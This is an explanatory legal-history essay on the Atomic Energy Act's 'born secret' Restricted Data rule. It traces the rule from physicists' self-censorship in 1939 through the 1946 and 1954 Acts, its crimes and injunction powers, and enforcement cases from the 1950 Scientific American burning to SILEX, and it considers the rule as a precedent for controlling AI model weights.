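# The Atomic Energy Act's born-secret rule as a precedent for regulating knowledge and AI model weights

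## What does it mean for information to be born secret, and where did the idea come from?

The Atomic Energy Act governs nuclear weapons, nuclear materials and nuclear power in the United States. Congress passed it in 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and rewrote it in 1954. The Act moved the wartime atomic project from the Army to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, and created a legal category of information called Restricted Data. This category covers all data on nuclear weapons and on the production of nuclear material, except what the government has declassified. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified" because it is secret from the moment someone first works it out, without anyone having to classify it.

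In ordinary classification, information that the government owns or controls becomes secret only when an official acting under a presidential order decides that its release would harm national security and marks it accordingly. By contrast, officials cannot add information to the Restricted Data category, only remove it, as Quist explains in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*. The New York City Bar Association drew the same contrast in 1967, calling nuclear data "born secret" and all other defence information "born free". Its comments appear in the House Committee on Government Operations' report *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

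A physicist with no security clearance or government funding could work out a principle of weapon design from library books and write it in a notebook at home. Under the Atomic Energy Act, as the Commission interpreted it, that notebook would already contain Restricted Data, even if no one ever told the physicist. By contrast, President Carter's 1978 order on classification barred officials from classifying such private research unless the government acquired a property interest in it.

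Such a rule is a prior restraint, the legal term for a government order or licence rule that stops speech before publication. Other laws penalise speech afterwards, as when a newspaper pays damages for printing a libel. Anyone who wants to publish Restricted Data lawfully needs the government to declassify it first, and the government can ask a court to stop those who do not wait, as it did in 1979 when *The Progressive* magazine planned an article on the hydrogen bomb. American courts are deeply suspicious of prior restraints, and much of the legal trouble with the Act comes from its use of one.

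The question of extending the rule to artificial intelligence arises because of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has the file of weights can run the model, and the file is easy to copy. Some developers let anyone download it (an open-weight model), while others keep it and sell access through their own service. Suppose a model has hazardous expertise, meaning it can give real help to someone trying to cause mass harm, for example with a nuclear or biological weapon. If a private company made the model, ordinary classification does not obviously cover it, and once the file is public, no order can recall the copies. A born-secret rule would apply to the weights as soon as they existed, regardless of who trained them or why. This makes the nuclear precedent tempting, and it is a reason to look closely at how Congress came to write the rule.

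### Physicists censor themselves, 1939–1940

Nuclear secrecy began as a private arrangement among physicists. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann showed in Berlin that neutrons split the uranium nucleus. By March 1939, further work indicated that each split releases two or three more neutrons, which made a chain reaction, and perhaps an enormously powerful bomb, look possible. By then Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist at Columbia University, had started asking colleagues to withhold their results because he feared what Nazi Germany would do with them.

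Under his scheme, physicists would still send their papers to the journals, which would record the date to protect their claim to the discovery but delay publication. The editors of the main journals and most of the American and British physicists in the field agreed. Quist blames the scheme's failure in 1939 on poor communication, chiefly with Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research, and on Americans who saw no need for it.

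The government's Advisory Committee on Uranium, set up in October 1939, had no interest in controlling information either. At a meeting in April 1940, Admiral Harold Bowen suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they thought necessary. Szilard had withheld one of his own papers that February. In June 1940, eighteen months before the United States entered the war, the physicist Gregory Breit formalized the practice through the National Research Council. A committee read papers on fission before publication, sent the sensitive ones to a short list of researchers, and promised their authors eventual publication under the original date. The historian Spencer Weart reckoned that the physicists' self-censorship had taken more than a year to become "fairly complete".

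One of the withheld papers has become the standard example of secrecy that worked. It reported how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and indicated that graphite would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. The American reactor effort went ahead with graphite. German physicists made similar measurements but, according to Quist, got them wrong. They turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it. Quist suggests that their programme might have gone differently if they had read the American paper.

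*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024) disputes much of this. In the usual story, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, who tested graphite in Heidelberg in January 1941, left air gaps between their bricks and overlooked impurities. The 2024 paper draws on technical analyses of American and German graphite and the history of the experiments, and concludes that Bothe was right that the graphite Germany had was impractical for a reactor. It adds that neither Bothe's figures nor Enrico Fermi's American ones should be taken at face value, because both men used an incorrect value for how carbon scatters neutrons. If so, the secrecy withheld only the news that better graphite would work, and did not preserve a German mistake. Whether Germany could have made such graphite during the war is a guess.

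The scheme was very different from a born-secret rule. It had no legal force, so any participant could refuse, and it depended on a small number of people who feared the same enemy and mostly knew one another.

### From the Manhattan Project to the 1946 Act

The Army took over the bomb project in June 1942 and made its secrecy systematic. Under General Leslie Groves, who ran what became the Manhattan Project, people learned only what their own task required. Quist traces this practice, known as compartmentalisation and often attributed to the military, to civilian scientists in a government research council, who adopted it in 1940 to convince the armed services that professors could keep secrets. The Manhattan Project extended rigorous controls for the first time to large numbers of people in private companies and universities. Just before the bombing of Hiroshima, barely twenty officials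 had formal access to information from every part of the project.

Richard Hewlett, the chief historian of the Department of Energy, traces the later law to the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. In a study he wrote for a House subcommittee in May 1980, which the House Committee on Government Operations printed as an appendix to its report, he describes everything about the project, down to its existence, as "born classified". That is a fair description of the rules inside the project, but there were far fewer controls outside it. From 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors to avoid the subject of atomic energy, but it had no power to compel them. Alex Wellerstein's *A tale of openness and secrecy* (2012) notes that nuclear secrecy was assumed during the war to cover only material that government employees had generated.

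President Truman told Congress in October 1945 that the bomb was "too dangerous to fit into any of our usual concepts". The War Department already had a bill, known as May-Johnson, which military lawyers had drafted in the last weeks of the war. It would have let a new commission set secrecy guidelines much as the Army and Navy did, enforceable under the Espionage Act of 1917. Many Manhattan Project scientists lobbied hard against continued military control, and Truman withdrew his support for the bill.

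Senator Brien McMahon, then in his first term, introduced an alternative on 20 December 1945. His bill favoured the "free dissemination of basic scientific information". It tried to separate basic information (the results people could achieve) from related technical information (the methods of achieving them), and it allowed the commission to restrict only the methods, within the terms of the Espionage Act. Wellerstein (2013) writes in *Liminal 1946* that the original bill had no secrecy provisions whatsoever, which is a little too strong given the restriction on methods. The bill was strict about materials. It prohibited private ownership of fissionable material and of the plants that used it, and it gave the commission the related patents in return for compensation.

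Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected in 1945 with evidence of Soviet espionage in Canada's atomic work. In February 1946 Groves leaked the affair to the press, setting off a spy scare. According to Wellerstein, Groves himself was not very worried, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he thought important, but the leak badly damaged the lobby against secrecy. Senators who had been more cautious than the scientists from the beginning now had a reason to act.

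McMahon's committee rewrote the information section in April. It changed the title from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and added a clause to the policy statement at the front of the bill that made the common defence and security the "paramount objective". The committee had found the line between basic and technical information unworkable, so it replaced it with a single category, Restricted Data. This covered all data on atomic weapons, on the production of fissionable material and on its use for power, except what the Commission decided it could safely publish.

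The Manhattan Project offered a model for this default. Its declassification office had begun full operation the month before, on the principle that everything stayed secret until a reviewer released it. Hewlett argues that the new definition simply recognised the existing situation, and calls the definition "the seed of the 'born-classified' concept".

Conservatives in the House still thought the bill was a plot to give the secret of the bomb to the Soviet Union, and one motion to send it back to committee failed by only nine votes. The scientists put up little resistance. According to Wellerstein, their movement had lost its momentum by then, and they mostly wanted a law that did not leave the military in charge. Truman signed the bill on 1 August 1946.

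### How much of the rule did Congress intend?

A law can make government data secret by default without covering information that private researchers produce. Hewlett has no doubt that Congress leaned towards tight control in 1946, but he is much more cautious about whether it meant to include private information. Most of his study traces how the Commission, over some eighteen years, came to claim that the law did cover it, which Congress had never spelled out.

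The Commission at first treated the whole category as secret because most of what it owned fell within the definition. In July 1947 Attorney General Tom Clark advised it on what he called "off-project" work. He saw "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to cover such work too, but conceded that applying the section to private activities raised difficulties. He suggested an amendment to settle the matter, perhaps with the words "whatever the source of origin". The Commission forwarded his letter to the congressional committee in charge of atomic energy, but nothing happened.

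Through the 1950s the Commission could avoid deciding whether private research could produce Restricted Data, since it kept research on such data inside its own contracts and access agreements. It had to address the question in 1960, when several private companies proposed to develop a uranium enrichment technology on which European firms had done much of the recent work. The Commission amended its rules to cover the companies whether or not they wanted any government data, which implied that private research could generate Restricted Data by itself. The staff first stated explicitly in a draft regulation of July 1964 that the definition covered information from people who had never had any connection with the government's atomic work.

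The Justice Department was not convinced. Wayne Barrett, of its Office of Legal Counsel, told the Commission in 1965 that controlling private data would have been a drastic step, and that he would have expected Congress to mention it when explaining the Act's other controls. He admitted that the definition, read alone, could include private data. But he found that the sections the Commission relied on contained only a statement of policy, duties for contractors and licensees, and a power to protect data that people received through activities under the Act. He thought none of these gave the Commission authority over people not involved in those activities. Franklin Parks, the Commission's lawyer, answered that the provisions made sense only when read together and in light of the public fears of 1945. Hewlett judges that Parks did not strictly refute Barrett's points, but that the historical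 context he gave made the legal authority for the regulation look stronger. The Commission shelved the regulation in 1969.

Wellerstein explains the same text as the result of drafting that went wrong. As he reconstructs it, the definition was the last of several awkward attempts to let the Commission enforce secrecy without letting it decide what was secret. Congress would set the boundary by law, and the Commission could only choose what to release. Information was therefore secret before any official had looked at it, so a measure meant to limit official power produced the most sweeping secrecy rule in American law. He holds that the drafters were not thinking about private data, because the Act gave the government a monopoly over most nuclear technology and hardly anyone outside could generate any. His later book, which Harris (2021) reviews in *How nuclear information has been hidden*,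 describes the statute only as "open to the interpretation" that nuclear information is born secret.

Hewlett and Wellerstein differ more in emphasis than in their facts. Hewlett stresses wartime habit and the anxious mood of 1946, while Wellerstein stresses the accidents of a committee draft. Hewlett cites Secretary of War Robert Patterson's complaint to McMahon's committee that the Espionage Act did not stop people from communicating military information "discovered or developed by private persons". The senators therefore knew of the gap when they wrote "all data". This is evidence against the idea that private information never came up, and against the New York City Bar Association's 1967 claim that the 1946 hearings did not address the subject. But one witness's warning does not show that Congress decided to cover private information. Wellerstein's point about the monopoly explains why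 nobody pursued the warning, since senators who expected the government to own the whole field had little reason to think about outsiders.

Congress had another opportunity to change the definition in 1954, when it opened nuclear power to private industry and began to loosen the government's monopoly. The Attorney General had suggested new wording seven years earlier, but Congress left the definition essentially as it was. It may have accepted the broad reading, or it may still not have considered the question.

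## How does the Act control information, step by step?

The provisions that grew out of the 1946 bargain are now in Title 42 of the U.S. Code. They define Restricted Data, set out a procedure for releasing information, list a few crimes and let the government ask a court for an injunction. They still refer to "the Commission", although Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and its powers over Restricted Data now belong mainly to the Department of Energy.

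### What counts as Restricted Data

Section 2014 defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" any of three subjects:

1. the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons";
2. the "production of special nuclear material", which chiefly means plutonium and enriched uranium;
3. the use of that material to produce energy.

The one exception is data that the government has declassified or removed from the category under section 2162, as the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page also states. Other definitions in Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* make the weapons item broader than it looks. "Design" includes drawings and specifications, the information in them, and the research data behind that information. An "atomic weapon" can be a prototype or a test device, but not a missile that is separable from its warhead.

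The definition of Restricted Data doesn't mention author, owner, date or harm. The same part of the Act defines "defense information" as information in a category that an authorised agency has determined to affect national defence, but Restricted Data needs no such determination. A new fact about weapon design is data on a listed subject, and ordinarily nobody can have declassified it before it was known, so the wording alone makes it born secret.

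The Act also directs readers to infer Congress's intent from the wording of its definitions. This supports reading "all data" literally, to include a private researcher's data, but it does not answer Wayne Barrett's 1965 objection, which was about the Act's other sections.

The 1954 rewrite explicitly added "design" to the definition of Restricted Data, but its larger change was to who could see the data. The Act now aimed to encourage "widespread participation" in peaceful uses of atomic energy, which was impossible if companies could not read the government's reactor research. The Commission began issuing access permits. Under a version of the permit rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (1976), a permit holder could obtain some kinds of Restricted Data, but nothing Top Secret or about the design, manufacture or use of weapons.

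### How information leaves the category, and how some of it can return

Under section 2162(a) of the U.S. Code, the Energy Department must determine "from time to time" which Restricted Data "can be published without undue risk to the common defense and security", and then declassify that data. Under the stricter 1946 test, officials could release data only if publication would not adversely affect defence and security. Since 1954 they have been able to accept some risk, provided they do not consider it undue. If the data mainly concern the military use of weapons, the Defense Department must agree, and the President settles any disagreement.

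Restricted Data stays classified, however old it is, until an authorised official declassifies it. Ordinary classified documents can carry a date on which they become public automatically, but the department's regulation, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), rules this out for Restricted Data. Someone who is refused a document can appeal within the department, but not to the interagency panel that hears appeals over ordinary classified information.

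The 1954 Act added another way for information to leave the Restricted Data category. Military units needed details such as the location and power of weapons, and the Restricted Data system was cumbersome for them. Section 2162(d) therefore requires the Energy Department to remove data from the category if it and the Defense Department jointly find that the data relates mainly to the military use of weapons and that the armed forces can protect it adequately as ordinary defence information. This material is called Formerly Restricted Data, but it is still classified, and the government can share it with another country only under a formal agreement for cooperation. Section 2162(e) lets intelligence agencies handle information about foreign nuclear programmes in a similar way.

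For decades this transfer went in only one direction. In August 2011, Energy Secretary Steven Chu asked Congress to make it reversible, as the Federation of American Scientists reported in *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as "Restricted Data"*. Chu wrote that some sensitive design information had moved to the looser category with the rest and needed stricter protection than the military and intelligence agencies could then give it. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, of the department's classification office, had said in 2010 that this category held "some of the most sensitive design information".

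Congress granted the request in a law of 2 January 2013. According to the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, the two departments may now jointly restore weapon design information to the category if the needs that led them to remove it have ended or diminished, it would be better protected as Restricted Data, and restoring it is in the interest of national security. The Department of Energy can do the same with foreign nuclear information if the Director of National Intelligence agrees.

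Quist's rule that officials can only take information out of the category thus has a narrow exception. Everything the 2013 power covers is still classified, so restoring it changes how the government protects the information but does not make public information secret again. Section 2162 contains no similar power over declassified data. However, if new information emerges in a subject area that the department has already declassified, the regulation allows its Director of Classification to decide that the new information is Restricted Data, unless it has already spread widely in the open literature.

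### The crimes

No section makes it a crime merely to know or possess Restricted Data. The offences, with the maximum penalties now in the Code, are these:

| Section | Conduct | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2274(a) | Communicating Restricted Data to anyone | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life in prison; or a term of years, a $100,000 fine, or both |
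| 2274(b) | Communicating Restricted Data to anyone | Reason to believe the data will be used for either of those ends | Ten years in prison, a $50,000 fine, or both |
| 2275 | Acquiring Restricted Data | Intent, as in 2274(a) | Life in prison; or a term of years, a $100,000 fine, or both |
| 2276 | Removing, hiding, altering or destroying Restricted Data documents used in producing nuclear material or in certain research | Intent, as in 2274(a) | Life in prison; or a term of years, a $20,000 fine, or both |
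| 2277 | Disclosure by an insider to an unauthorised person | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that the data are Restricted Data and the recipient is unauthorised | $12,500 fine |

Section 2274 applies to anyone who has the information "lawfully or unlawfully", so it can reach an author who stole nothing and broke no promise. It covers "information" as well as documents, so a conversation can violate it. It also covers attempts and conspiracies.

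The speaker must have either intent or reason to believe. A spy who passes on a design to help a foreign government has intent. Reason to believe does not require wanting that result. A prosecutor would have to show that the speaker knew facts from which a reasonable person would conclude that the data "will be utilized" to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation. Taken literally, "will be" is demanding, because a mere possibility of misuse is not enough. But the prosecutor need not show any injury to the United States, since an advantage to "any foreign nation", including an ally, also counts.

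Section 2274 also does not specify whether the speaker must know that the information is Restricted Data. A court might well read in such a requirement, but a defendant would have a harder time arguing for it because Congress included it explicitly in section 2277.

Section 2277 in the U.S. Code is a separate rule for insiders. It covers current and former federal employees, members of the armed forces, contractors, licensees and the employees of contractors and licensees. The government must prove only that the insider knowingly gave Restricted Data to an unauthorised person, with reason to know that the data was restricted and the person unauthorised. It does not have to show harm, foreign advantage or bad motive. The penalty is correspondingly light, with no prison term. The rule applies to anyone who has ever worked for a contractor of any federal agency, even in a job unrelated to nuclear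 energy. It also applies to outsiders who conspire with others to communicate or receive the data.

Congress removed the death penalty from the Act in 1969. In 1999 it raised the fines for intentional communication and for insiders fivefold, but it raised the fine under section 2274(b) fiftyfold, from $10,000 to $500,000. A year later it cut that fine to $50,000 and backdated the change, so the $500,000 was probably a drafting error.

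The FBI investigates suspected violations. Only the Attorney General may bring a case, and only after advising the department. The government has ten years to charge someone under sections 2274 to 2276. Other laws, such as the Espionage Act, also apply.

### Stopping a disclosure before it happens

Under Section 2280 of the U.S. Code, if the Energy Department judges that someone "is about to engage" in a violation of the Act, the Attorney General may ask a court for an order to stop it. If the department shows that the violation is coming, the judge may grant a temporary or permanent injunction.

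The injunction section creates no new prohibition, so the government has to identify a provision that the disclosure would violate. For a private author with no ill intent, the obvious candidate is section 2274(b), so the argument in court will be largely about that section's "reason to believe" requirement. A judge decides the question without a jury, and the injunction section does not specify how strong the government's evidence must be. In a criminal case, a prosecutor would have to prove the same facts beyond reasonable doubt.

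The government can also influence what an author has reason to believe. If officials write to the author before publication, stating that the manuscript contains Restricted Data and would help other countries build weapons, the author will find it much harder to claim ignorance, which would otherwise be an outsider's best defence. The letter does not prove that the officials are right. Whether the First Amendment permits an injunction on this basis is a separate question.

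### How the Energy Department treats private information

The statute gives no procedure for deciding whether a private person's idea is Restricted Data. The department supplied one in Part 1045 of its regulations, which it issued in 1997 and revised in *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). Part 1045 applies to anyone who generates information that might be Restricted Data, even without a government connection.

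New information that fits the definition is "presumed classified" until the Director of Classification rules on it. To classify it, the Director must find that its unauthorised release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk, a condition absent from the statutory definition. *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists the criteria. RD is Restricted Data, and FRD and TFNI are categories that the government has split off from it. The Director considers whether the information is already widely known or obvious to experts, whether it would help other states or terrorists acquire weapons, and whether publishing it would benefit public debate or the economy. The Director cannot classify information if there is significant doubt that it needs to be secret. The department presumes that basic science is unclassified and that detailed designs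 of nuclear explosives are Restricted Data.

The rules are stricter for private information. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify it, in writing, and neither can delegate the decision. The department must then announce in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, that it has made a determination, but the notice need not reveal any details.

This procedure is hard to reconcile with born secrecy. If private information becomes Restricted Data only when the Secretary signs, then it was not born secret, and the rule resembles ordinary classification by a very senior official. The department could reply that Congress wrote the definition, that a regulation cannot narrow it, and that the Secretary merely confirms a status the information already had. A defendant would answer that the government should follow its own rules, and that without a signature there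 is no Restricted Data to disclose. Both arguments have support in the texts. In practice, the signature requirement is still a safeguard, because junior officials cannot declare private information to be Restricted Data.

Part 1045 is a less secure safeguard than a statute would be, because the department can let it expire. In May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) set out to attach expiry dates to many of the department's regulations, under a presidential order to cut energy rules. Part 1045 would have expired after five years unless the department extended it. The department withdrew the measure on 9 July after receiving adverse comments, but according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), it had issued a companion proposal with the same goal and may still act on it. If Part 1045 expired, the requirement for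 the Secretary's signature and the tests for undue risk would end too, while "all data" would remain in the statute.

### A student with library books

This section follows an invented physics student who, like the physicist with the notebook, has no clearance or government funding and works out a weapon concept from published books. Similar real cases exist, but an invented one is easier to match to the Act's clauses step by step.

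The definition may already apply while the student is only thinking, because Part 1045 defines information as facts, data or knowledge, as opposed to the medium that holds them. But the student has committed no crime. Section 2274 applies only to someone who communicates the information, or attempts or conspires to do so. Section 2275 punishes acquiring Restricted Data, and a prosecutor might argue that working something out counts as acquiring it. The prosecutor would also have to prove that the student meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

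Once the concept is written in a notebook, the Secretary of Energy could issue a written determination that the notebook contains Restricted Data, but keeping the notebook is still not an offence under any of the sections above. Burning it is not an offence either, because section 2276 covers only documents used in producing nuclear material, or in research that uses such material or that the government conducts or funds, and it applies only to people with hostile intent.

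Showing the notebook to a friend is communication, and section 2274 covers communication to "any individual". The government would have to show that the concept falls within the definition of Restricted Data, that nobody has declassified it, and that the student had reason to believe the friend, or someone further along, would use it to harm the United States or benefit another country. If the friend is a classmate who wants help checking the algebra, the government would have almost no case. If the friend works for a foreign weapons programme and the student knows it, the case is strong, and if the student also intended to help that programme, section 2274(a) would apply, with a possible life sentence. The friend commits no offence by reading the notebook without hostile intent. If the student had a summer job with a federal contractor, section 2277 might apply, and the government would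 not need to show any prospect of harm. It would still need to prove that the student knew, or had reason to believe, that the concept was Restricted Data.

The government's case is strongest if the student posts the concept online, because foreign governments can read it there. The student would answer that those governments can also read the published sources, and that if the sources were enough for a student, a state's weapons scientists would gain nothing from the post. The government could reply that a correct synthesis saves time and prevents false starts, and that even a small saving is an advantage. The Act does not define "advantage", so the outcome would depend heavily on how a court interpreted the word.

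If the government learned of the plan in advance, it could seek an injunction under section 2280 instead of prosecuting. It would have to persuade a judge that the concept was Restricted Data, which means presenting evidence about the information it wanted to hide. Once the post is up, an injunction can do little about the copies. Publication does not declassify the concept, but under *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, the department will consider declassifying leaked information if the disclosure is sufficiently authoritative or credible. Until the concept is declassified, anyone with access to Restricted Data who comes across the post must not confirm that it is secret or correct.

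## How has the rule been applied to people outside the government?

The government has seldom used its legal powers to enforce the rule against people outside government. Its only known requests for injunctions under the Act came in 1979, when it sued *The Progressive* and then a student newspaper in California to stop them from publishing material about the hydrogen bomb. In the other well-documented episodes, officials got what they wanted, or gave up, without going to court.

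### A burned magazine, 1950

In the spring of 1950, *Scientific American* was running a series on the hydrogen bomb, which President Truman had recently decided to develop. The second article, by the Cornell physicist Hans Bethe, urged the country to reconsider. Bethe had sent a draft to colleagues, and a copy reached the Atomic Energy Commission. According to a 2020 *Scientific American* article by the historian Alfred McCoy, the Commission sent a telegram barring publication when the magazine had already printed part of its April issue. When Gerard Piel, who ran the magazine, asked exactly what the Commission objected to, it replied that any details could compromise national security.

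After a closed-door meeting, the Commission let the article appear with cuts, which Time reported as four technical paragraphs. Printers melted down the type, and the proofs and 3,000 finished copies were incinerated. MuckRock's *Read the Scientific American article the government deemed too dangerous to publish* describes this as a government raid on the magazine's offices. McCoy's account, which relies on Piel's recollections, describes a negotiation in which one of Piel's partners suggested the burning and the security officers agreed. McCoy's account is more detailed and probably better.

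Piel then telephoned the *New York Times*, which put the story on its front page on 1 April. He feared that someone would leak the affair to Senator Joseph McCarthy and make the magazine look disloyal. According to Physics Today's *H-Bomb Talk Restricted* (1950), Piel said that some of the deleted statements had already appeared in print.

This was an imperfect test of whether the rule covers private information. The magazine was private, but Bethe had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, and the Commission could reasonably suspect that his article drew on what he had learned there.

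### Centrifuges and permits, 1960–1969

The companies that took up the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, in 1960 posed a harder problem because they could develop it without government help. The Commission feared that the centrifuge would make bomb material cheap to produce in small, easily hidden plants. But it could not simply refuse the companies, because American policy was to win the world market in nuclear technology.

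The Commission responded with the access permit. Under its terms, according to Hewlett's study for the House Committee on Government Operations, a company had to give the Commission all the technical data it produced and license its inventions to the government in return for royalties. The staff admitted that the Commission did not normally take private companies' proprietary information, but argued that the centrifuge justified an exception. From April 1961, these terms applied even to companies that wanted no government data.

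By late 1963 the permits no longer seemed enough. Some companies had contracts abroad, and others were building commercial devices that would also help someone make nuclear material. The staff considered forbidding private people to share or receive any Restricted Data about centrifuges, but rejected the idea because it would have raised "in the sharpest focus" the question of whether the government was taking property without due process or compensation. Instead they drafted the regulation on private data that the Commission shelved in 1969. The Justice Department had accepted a version of it only after asking the Commission to remove the references to criminal penalties.

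The Commission then went back to using no-cost contracts, as it had in the 1950s. The government paid the company nothing, and the company agreed to follow the government's secrecy rules. This avoided the question of whether the Act covered outsiders, because a company that signed became a contractor, and section 2277 plainly covers contractors. In 1967 the Commission's General Counsel had objected to a regulation that would make private people sign such contracts, calling it "very unorthodox" because governments ordinarily give orders rather than bargain. Hewlett records no company that challenged any of these arrangements in court.

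### KMS Fusion, 1969–1981

KMS Industries, a research company in Michigan, wanted to ignite small pellets of fusion fuel with powerful lasers and eventually build power plants. The idea came from its consultant Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego. Some of the physics overlapped with that of the hydrogen bomb, so the Commission considered the work Restricted Data.

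In Wellerstein's *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (2008), Brueckner recalled that the Commission's security officials told him in 1969 to stop his work because it was classified. He and the company's founder, Keeve Siegel, appealed to the commissioners, who let the project go ahead after what Brueckner remembered as a few months' delay. He described the Commission as strict but fair, though Wellerstein notes that the letters from the time give a different impression. Hewlett reports that the Commission handled this case and similar ones with no-cost contracts.

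The company, which set up a subsidiary called KMS Fusion, was now competing with the government laboratories that had a say in what it could publish. In 1972 scientists from the Livermore weapons laboratory described their own laser-fusion work in *Nature*. Brueckner had no advance notice and was upset that they could publish things the secrecy rules had kept out of his papers. Private pressure may still have helped loosen the rules, since Inverse links the declassification of Livermore's early work to Brueckner's patent filings. KMS reported in 1974 that it had produced fusion neutrons, but its pellets never reached the ignition its calculations had predicted. Brueckner left that year, and the company later collapsed.

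This information was probably never purely private. Brueckner had consulted at Los Alamos in 1953 and knew how the hydrogen bomb worked. He conceded to Wellerstein that this knowledge might have influenced his early designs, though he denied stealing anything. The government also funded his first calculations. Brueckner said the money came from the Commission, while Scienceline reported that it came from the Defense Department.

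The dispute over Brueckner's patent lasted longer than the one over his company. He applied in July 1970, and in October the government imposed a secrecy order, which forbids an inventor to disclose an invention and holds up the patent. The government lifted the order in 1974, but the Patent Office then refused the patent because it considered the invention useful only in a weapon. An appeals court reversed that decision in 1980, with the Department of Energy supporting Brueckner, and the patent issued in October 1981.

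Such secrecy orders rest on a separate law, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, but the department used them to protect Restricted Data. Anyone who makes an invention useful in producing nuclear material must either file a patent application, which the department can inspect, or report the invention to the department. In 1980 the department was sponsoring secrecy orders on 76 privately owned patent applications, all of which it judged to contain Restricted Data. Orders on private applications had lasted an average of eleven years. These little-known inventors are probably the largest group of outsiders the rule has affected.

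### Two students, 1976–1979

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, wrote a term paper that set out a design for an atomic bomb, using only public sources. He wanted to show that plutonium needed better protection, because an average physics student who got some might be able to work out how to build a bomb. By his own account, a Pakistani official tried to obtain the paper, and Phillips told the FBI.

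Later accounts often say that the government classified Phillips's paper. This is plausible, but no surviving public record confirms it, and the Department of Energy was not required to announce such decisions until its 1997 regulations. Nobody prosecuted Phillips, who later published a book about the episode. The government has never said whether his design would have worked.

The case of Dmitri Rotow, a Harvard student, is better documented. In additional views printed with the House committee's report, Representative Paul McCloskey wrote that Rotow found a weapons document in the public library at Los Alamos in May 1978, and that the department classified the paper he wrote about it. Rotow returned a year later, on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union, to find out what else was on the shelves. He copied another document, and a librarian who was watching discovered that officials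 had declassified it by mistake. Department officials suspected that someone inside had leaked information to Rotow, but the government did not charge him.

Both students were retracing work that government scientists had done decades earlier. Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, distinguishes such disputes with individual authors from cases such as KMS, which involved new technology. Under the rule, a student who independently works out an old secret is still not free to publish it, and a company's new invention can be secret even if the government never had it.

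### SILEX, 2001

The clearest case of the second kind involves a process for enriching uranium with lasers. The Australian company Silex Systems had been developing it since 1992, and in 1996 USEC, an American enrichment company that the government privatised two years later, bought the rights to evaluate and develop it. On 26 June 2001 the Department of Energy announced in the *Federal Register* that the Secretary had classified "certain elements" of the process as privately generated Restricted Data. This was the first such notice under the 1997 rules.

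Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) called this the first use of the power over private information in more than twenty years. An official told the newsletter that the classification process had been "non-adversarial", and the owners did not contest the decision. They had good reasons not to, since a company that hopes to build enrichment plants in the United States needs federal licences, and secrecy keeps its methods from competitors. In 2012 regulators licensed a plant in North Carolina that would use the enrichment process, despite objections from the Federation of American Scientists and other arms control groups that the technology could make it easier for other countries to get bomb material.

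SILEX was probably not the only such case. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, who ran the department's classification office, later recalled at least one other, involving a different laser enrichment method. He also said that officials had long approached private researchers to tell them their work needed review. In 1972 the Commission published a notice instructing "any person" working on isotope separation to report as soon as a method succeeded.

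That notice is part of a policy that is hard to reconcile with the idea of information born secret. Quist says that research on most new enrichment methods may proceed openly and becomes classified only when it shows a reasonable potential for producing practical quantities of material, a stage he calls "adolescence". Officials presumably preferred this to classifying every early idea in the field, most of which would come to nothing.

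### Who gets prosecuted

There have been few criminal cases under the Act, and the known convictions are of insiders and their accomplices. In 2021 the FBI arrested Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy nuclear engineer who had tried to sell submarine reactor secrets to a foreign country, and his wife Diana, a teacher. Both pleaded guilty to conspiring to communicate Restricted Data, and in 2022 a judge sentenced him to about 19 years and her to about 22. Diana was an outsider, but the information came from the government. No one is known to have been convicted of publishing or sharing Restricted Data that they had worked out for themselves.

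Even when a spy has passed on Restricted Data, prosecutors have often relied on other laws. Ben-Ami Kadish, a former engineer at an Army arsenal in New Jersey, gave classified documents to an Israeli handler between 1979 and 1985, including one that contained Restricted Data about nuclear weapons. In 2008 prosecutors charged him under the general espionage and foreign-agent laws. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to act as an unregistered agent of Israel and paid a $50,000 fine, with no prison term. The Los Alamos physicist Wen Ho Lee faced dozens of charges under the Atomic Energy Act in 1999, but he pleaded guilty only to a single count under the Espionage Act. That law covers all kinds of defence information, so prosecutors who use it need not argue about what counts as Restricted Data.

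Justice Department and FBI witnesses told Congress in March 1980 that they had little hope of convicting private authors, because they would have to prove an author's state of mind to a jury. Representative Bob Wilson, the senior Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, blamed the agencies for not trying hard enough.

### Why the government avoids court

When the government proves in court that a weapon design is Restricted Data, it comes close to confirming that the design is correct. If a foreign weapons programme has collected five different published accounts of how a bomb works, and American officials sue over one of them, the foreign scientists know which to study first. Judges can hear evidence behind closed doors, and a 1980 statute lets them substitute summaries for secret evidence in criminal trials, but the government cannot easily hide that it has brought a case.

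In its lawsuit against *The Progressive*, the government publicly filed a statement by the Secretary of Defense that the article correctly described, in general, the basic principles of a hydrogen bomb. The House committee called the release of this statement and a similar one by a weapons expert a serious breach of security, although the department maintained that the expert's statement was unclassified.

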